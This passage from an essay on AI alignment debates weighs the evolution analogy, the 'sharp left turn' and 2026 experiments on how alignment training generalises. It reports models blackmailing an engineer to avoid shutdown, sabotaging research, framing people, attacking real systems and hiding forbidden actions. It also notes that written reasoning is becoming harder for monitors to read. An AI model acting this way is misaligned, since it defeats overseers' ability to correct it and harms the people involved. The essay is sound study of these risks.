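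Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, that a model can understand friendliness without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They are right, so the ability to represent a goal removes only one of the obstacles evolution faced. Experiments are needed to determine whether training makes the model act on the goal.

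The supplement accepts that natural selection and gradient descent differ greatly, but argues that the differences make human-like values less likely in AI. Selection had to work through a small genome, which favoured simple solutions. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and genes for real friendship were simpler than genes for faking it in every situation. Gradient descent can train an enormous number of separate conversational patterns into a model, so it has less need of the simple solution.

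This resembles Zador's idea that a small genome acts as a regulariser. The HalfCheetah experiment offers some support, since networks generated from a compact genome adapted faster to stronger gravity. However, nobody has run a similar test for honesty, and experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also tends to find simple solutions. The supplement's claim that selection could learn only "a handful" of bits per generation relies on the older, tighter limits. Under the assumptions used earlier for human ancestors, the later ceiling is 200 bits. Even at that rate, a thousand generations supply only as much information as about 70,000 tokens of pretraining, so the contrast with gradient descent remains.

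Stressing these differences also weakens the original argument. If human friendship depended on a small genome and life in hunter-gatherer bands, human indifference to fitness may have depended on them too. Sourbut avoids this problem by defending a narrower claim, that selecting those who achieve X doesn't necessarily produce those who want X. The human case proves that selection can fail in this way, but a single case can't show how often it does, or whether it would when developers were trying to prevent it.

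### A lifetime as the training run

The argument so far has compared evolution to training. Pope and Byrnes think a human lifetime is a better match, because people's brains learn from rewards and failed predictions during life. Each modern person learns afresh in modern conditions, so Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same system on different data. A child who eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and comes to like it has learned exactly what the innate reward teaches. On this view, contraception and ice cream aren't examples of a trained system whose goals failed in new conditions.

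Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy, but he makes the same warning without it. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each to have high genetic fitness. She wrote their learning algorithm and innate rewards, tested them in Africa and then left them alone. When she returns in 2025, she finds people who care about the position of Jupiter, take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and satisfy their drive to explore by playing video games indoors. Ev represents the programmers of a future AI. She knew all the rewards and every detail of the learning algorithm, but still couldn't predict what people would want once they had transformed their surroundings.

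This supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument's, since goals that surprise a designer need not be hostile. Byrnes is still pessimistic. According to *more reactions to if anyone builds it everyone dies*, he agrees with about 90% of Yudkowsky and Soares's book but disputes some of its reasoning.

Unlike Ev, developers can also test a system before release, inspect its internal workings and intervene while it runs. Byrnes considers supervision an important difference, but doubts that tests can predict the behaviour of a system that keeps inventing new options for itself. Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge are more optimistic because people usually find it easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. For example, someone can oppose engineering a plague without knowing how to do it. An AI that had learned such preferences could therefore apply them to actions that nobody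 yet knows how to carry out.

Millidge and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether an AI's motives stay the same as its understanding of the world changes. Millidge's argument works if the AI is already robustly motivated to do what people want. Byrnes thinks new concepts and options could change what an apparently obedient system is trying to do, much as new technology changed how people act on their drives.

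### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to fields far outside its training but its good behaviour doesn't. He based this on human history. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, because abilities that had evolved for other purposes were general enough. Pope criticises a version of the argument in which evolution produced brains that gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, and gradient descent will likewise produce a fast learner inside an AI system.

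Pope replies that the human leap happened because culture let people pass on some of what they learned, whereas nearly everything that earlier animals learned was lost when they died. He estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

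This calculation arbitrarily treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. The comparison can also be made in bits. At 1 to 2 bits per waking second, a person stores roughly 400 to 800 million bits in 20 years. If culture keeps one part in 10,000 of that, it keeps 40,000 to 80,000 bits from a single person, which is a few hundred times selection's ceiling of 200 bits per generation for the whole population. Pope's ratio is uncertain, but his conclusion that culture removed a severe bottleneck is sound.

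Pope argues that AI training has no such bottleneck because developers get the most from their computation by training one big model rather than splitting it across millions of runs for far smaller ones. They train each new model from scratch, but this wastes little computation. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* similarly describes Pope's view as the claim that AI training has no comparable amount of wasted effort that a simple trick could put to use.

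Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, but the imbalance in computation between the loops was far smaller than in evolution. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop as in the outer loop. Later work achieved about the same performance with almost no inner loop. Pope still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems took over AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the leap in human capabilities, and thinks developers can study the risks beforehand in existing systems.

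Byrnes objects that Pope explains only part of what happened to humans. Cumulative progress requires new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way to keep building on them. Pope concentrates on how ideas spread, and language models spread ideas about as well as people do. But people can also judge whether an idea makes sense before they test it. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data or software to check their proofs.

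In early 2025 Byrnes thought that public AI models could not yet do all of this to any significant degree, partly because they couldn't permanently revise their knowledge. Those models are now almost two years old. More generally, he argues that human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people progressed from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them bigger brains or better training data. He expects AI systems to gain the same ability to improve through their own discoveries.

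A commenter on Byrnes's review doubts that any leap would be sudden, citing an estimate by Toby Ord that the computation for pretraining grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. By that estimate, a 10% gain in accuracy takes almost seven times as much computation. Byrnes answers that such figures describe what happens when people build larger models, not what happens when a system learns by itself. Pope expects such a system to be limited by its need for new data from every field it enters. Byrnes thinks judgement matters more, since some scientists make far more progress than others with the same amount of measurement.

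Byrnes gives a good reason to think that an AI system could keep learning far beyond what people have taught it, but the human case is weak evidence of how quickly this would happen. A hundred thousand years is short for evolution, only 5,000 generations, but very long for an engineer. A sudden leap would require AI systems to accumulate knowledge much faster than people did. Byrnes expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run and suggests it may take a couple of years.

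Much of the dispute depends on which part of AI development corresponds to a lifetime. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution in their argument about goals. The prediction of a sudden gain also requires a faster learner inside the trained system, and in-context learning is the obvious candidate. Pope and Byrnes instead compare training to a lifetime.

| Matching | Conclusion about goals | Conclusion about sudden gains |
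|---|---|---|
| Evolution is training, and nothing separate matches a lifetime | Training may instil desires that only accompany the reward | None, because there is no faster inner learner |
| Evolution is the design of the training setup, and a lifetime is training | Designers may not foresee what their rewards will teach | A leap is possible if systems can build on their own discoveries |
| Evolution is training, and a lifetime is learning in context | Desires from training may misfire as the model discovers new options | A leap is possible if learning in context becomes permanent |

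Pope's reply is weakest against the last of these matchings. A model loses what it learned in context when the context ends, unless it saves notes or its developers train on the record. An animal's learning is similarly lost when it dies, so AI may have such a bottleneck after all. Removing it would produce a leap whose size depends on how much useful learning models now lose, which is unknown.

### How alignment training generalises in practice

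Experiments on language models can test some of these claims without relying on an analogy with evolution. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, before the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. This shows that the behaviour developers train for doesn't by itself determine a model's values, and that developers can deliberately influence the inductive bias that helps determine them, which evolution could not do.

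In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far such influence extends. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tested several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

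| Extra training | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of this training with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right behaviour thus made little difference until they included good reasons for it. Training on dilemmas like those in the test also failed to reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Training on the advice data gave better results in that audit, although those data showed an AI talking to a person with a problem and never an AI facing its own dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations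 far more often than later models.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came mainly from pretraining. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When the model had to act through software tools, it apparently fell back on what it had learned from stories about AIs, many of them science fiction in which AIs go wrong. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Training another model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut that model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail.

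The same experiments bear on whether a model acts on the concepts it has. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to resort to blackmail less often, so knowing the intended values seems to help. But models gave one answer when asked what Claude believes and another when asked what they themselves believe. The answers differed even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right to separate understanding from motivation, though understanding and motivation appear less independent than their example of drunkenness suggests.

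The improvements also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the test used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it doesn't show that good values would survive training that rewards something else. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, and acknowledge that their audits can't rule out catastrophic actions in situations they haven't tested.

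*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a less favourable account of Anthropic's experience. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the results from May, in which some training generalised well and other training aimed at the same problem did not. Developers can choose their data, as breeders choose their animals, but they still have to find out by experiment which data work.

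Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Ev lacked this tool, and Lindsey also reports that it is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more work into monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.
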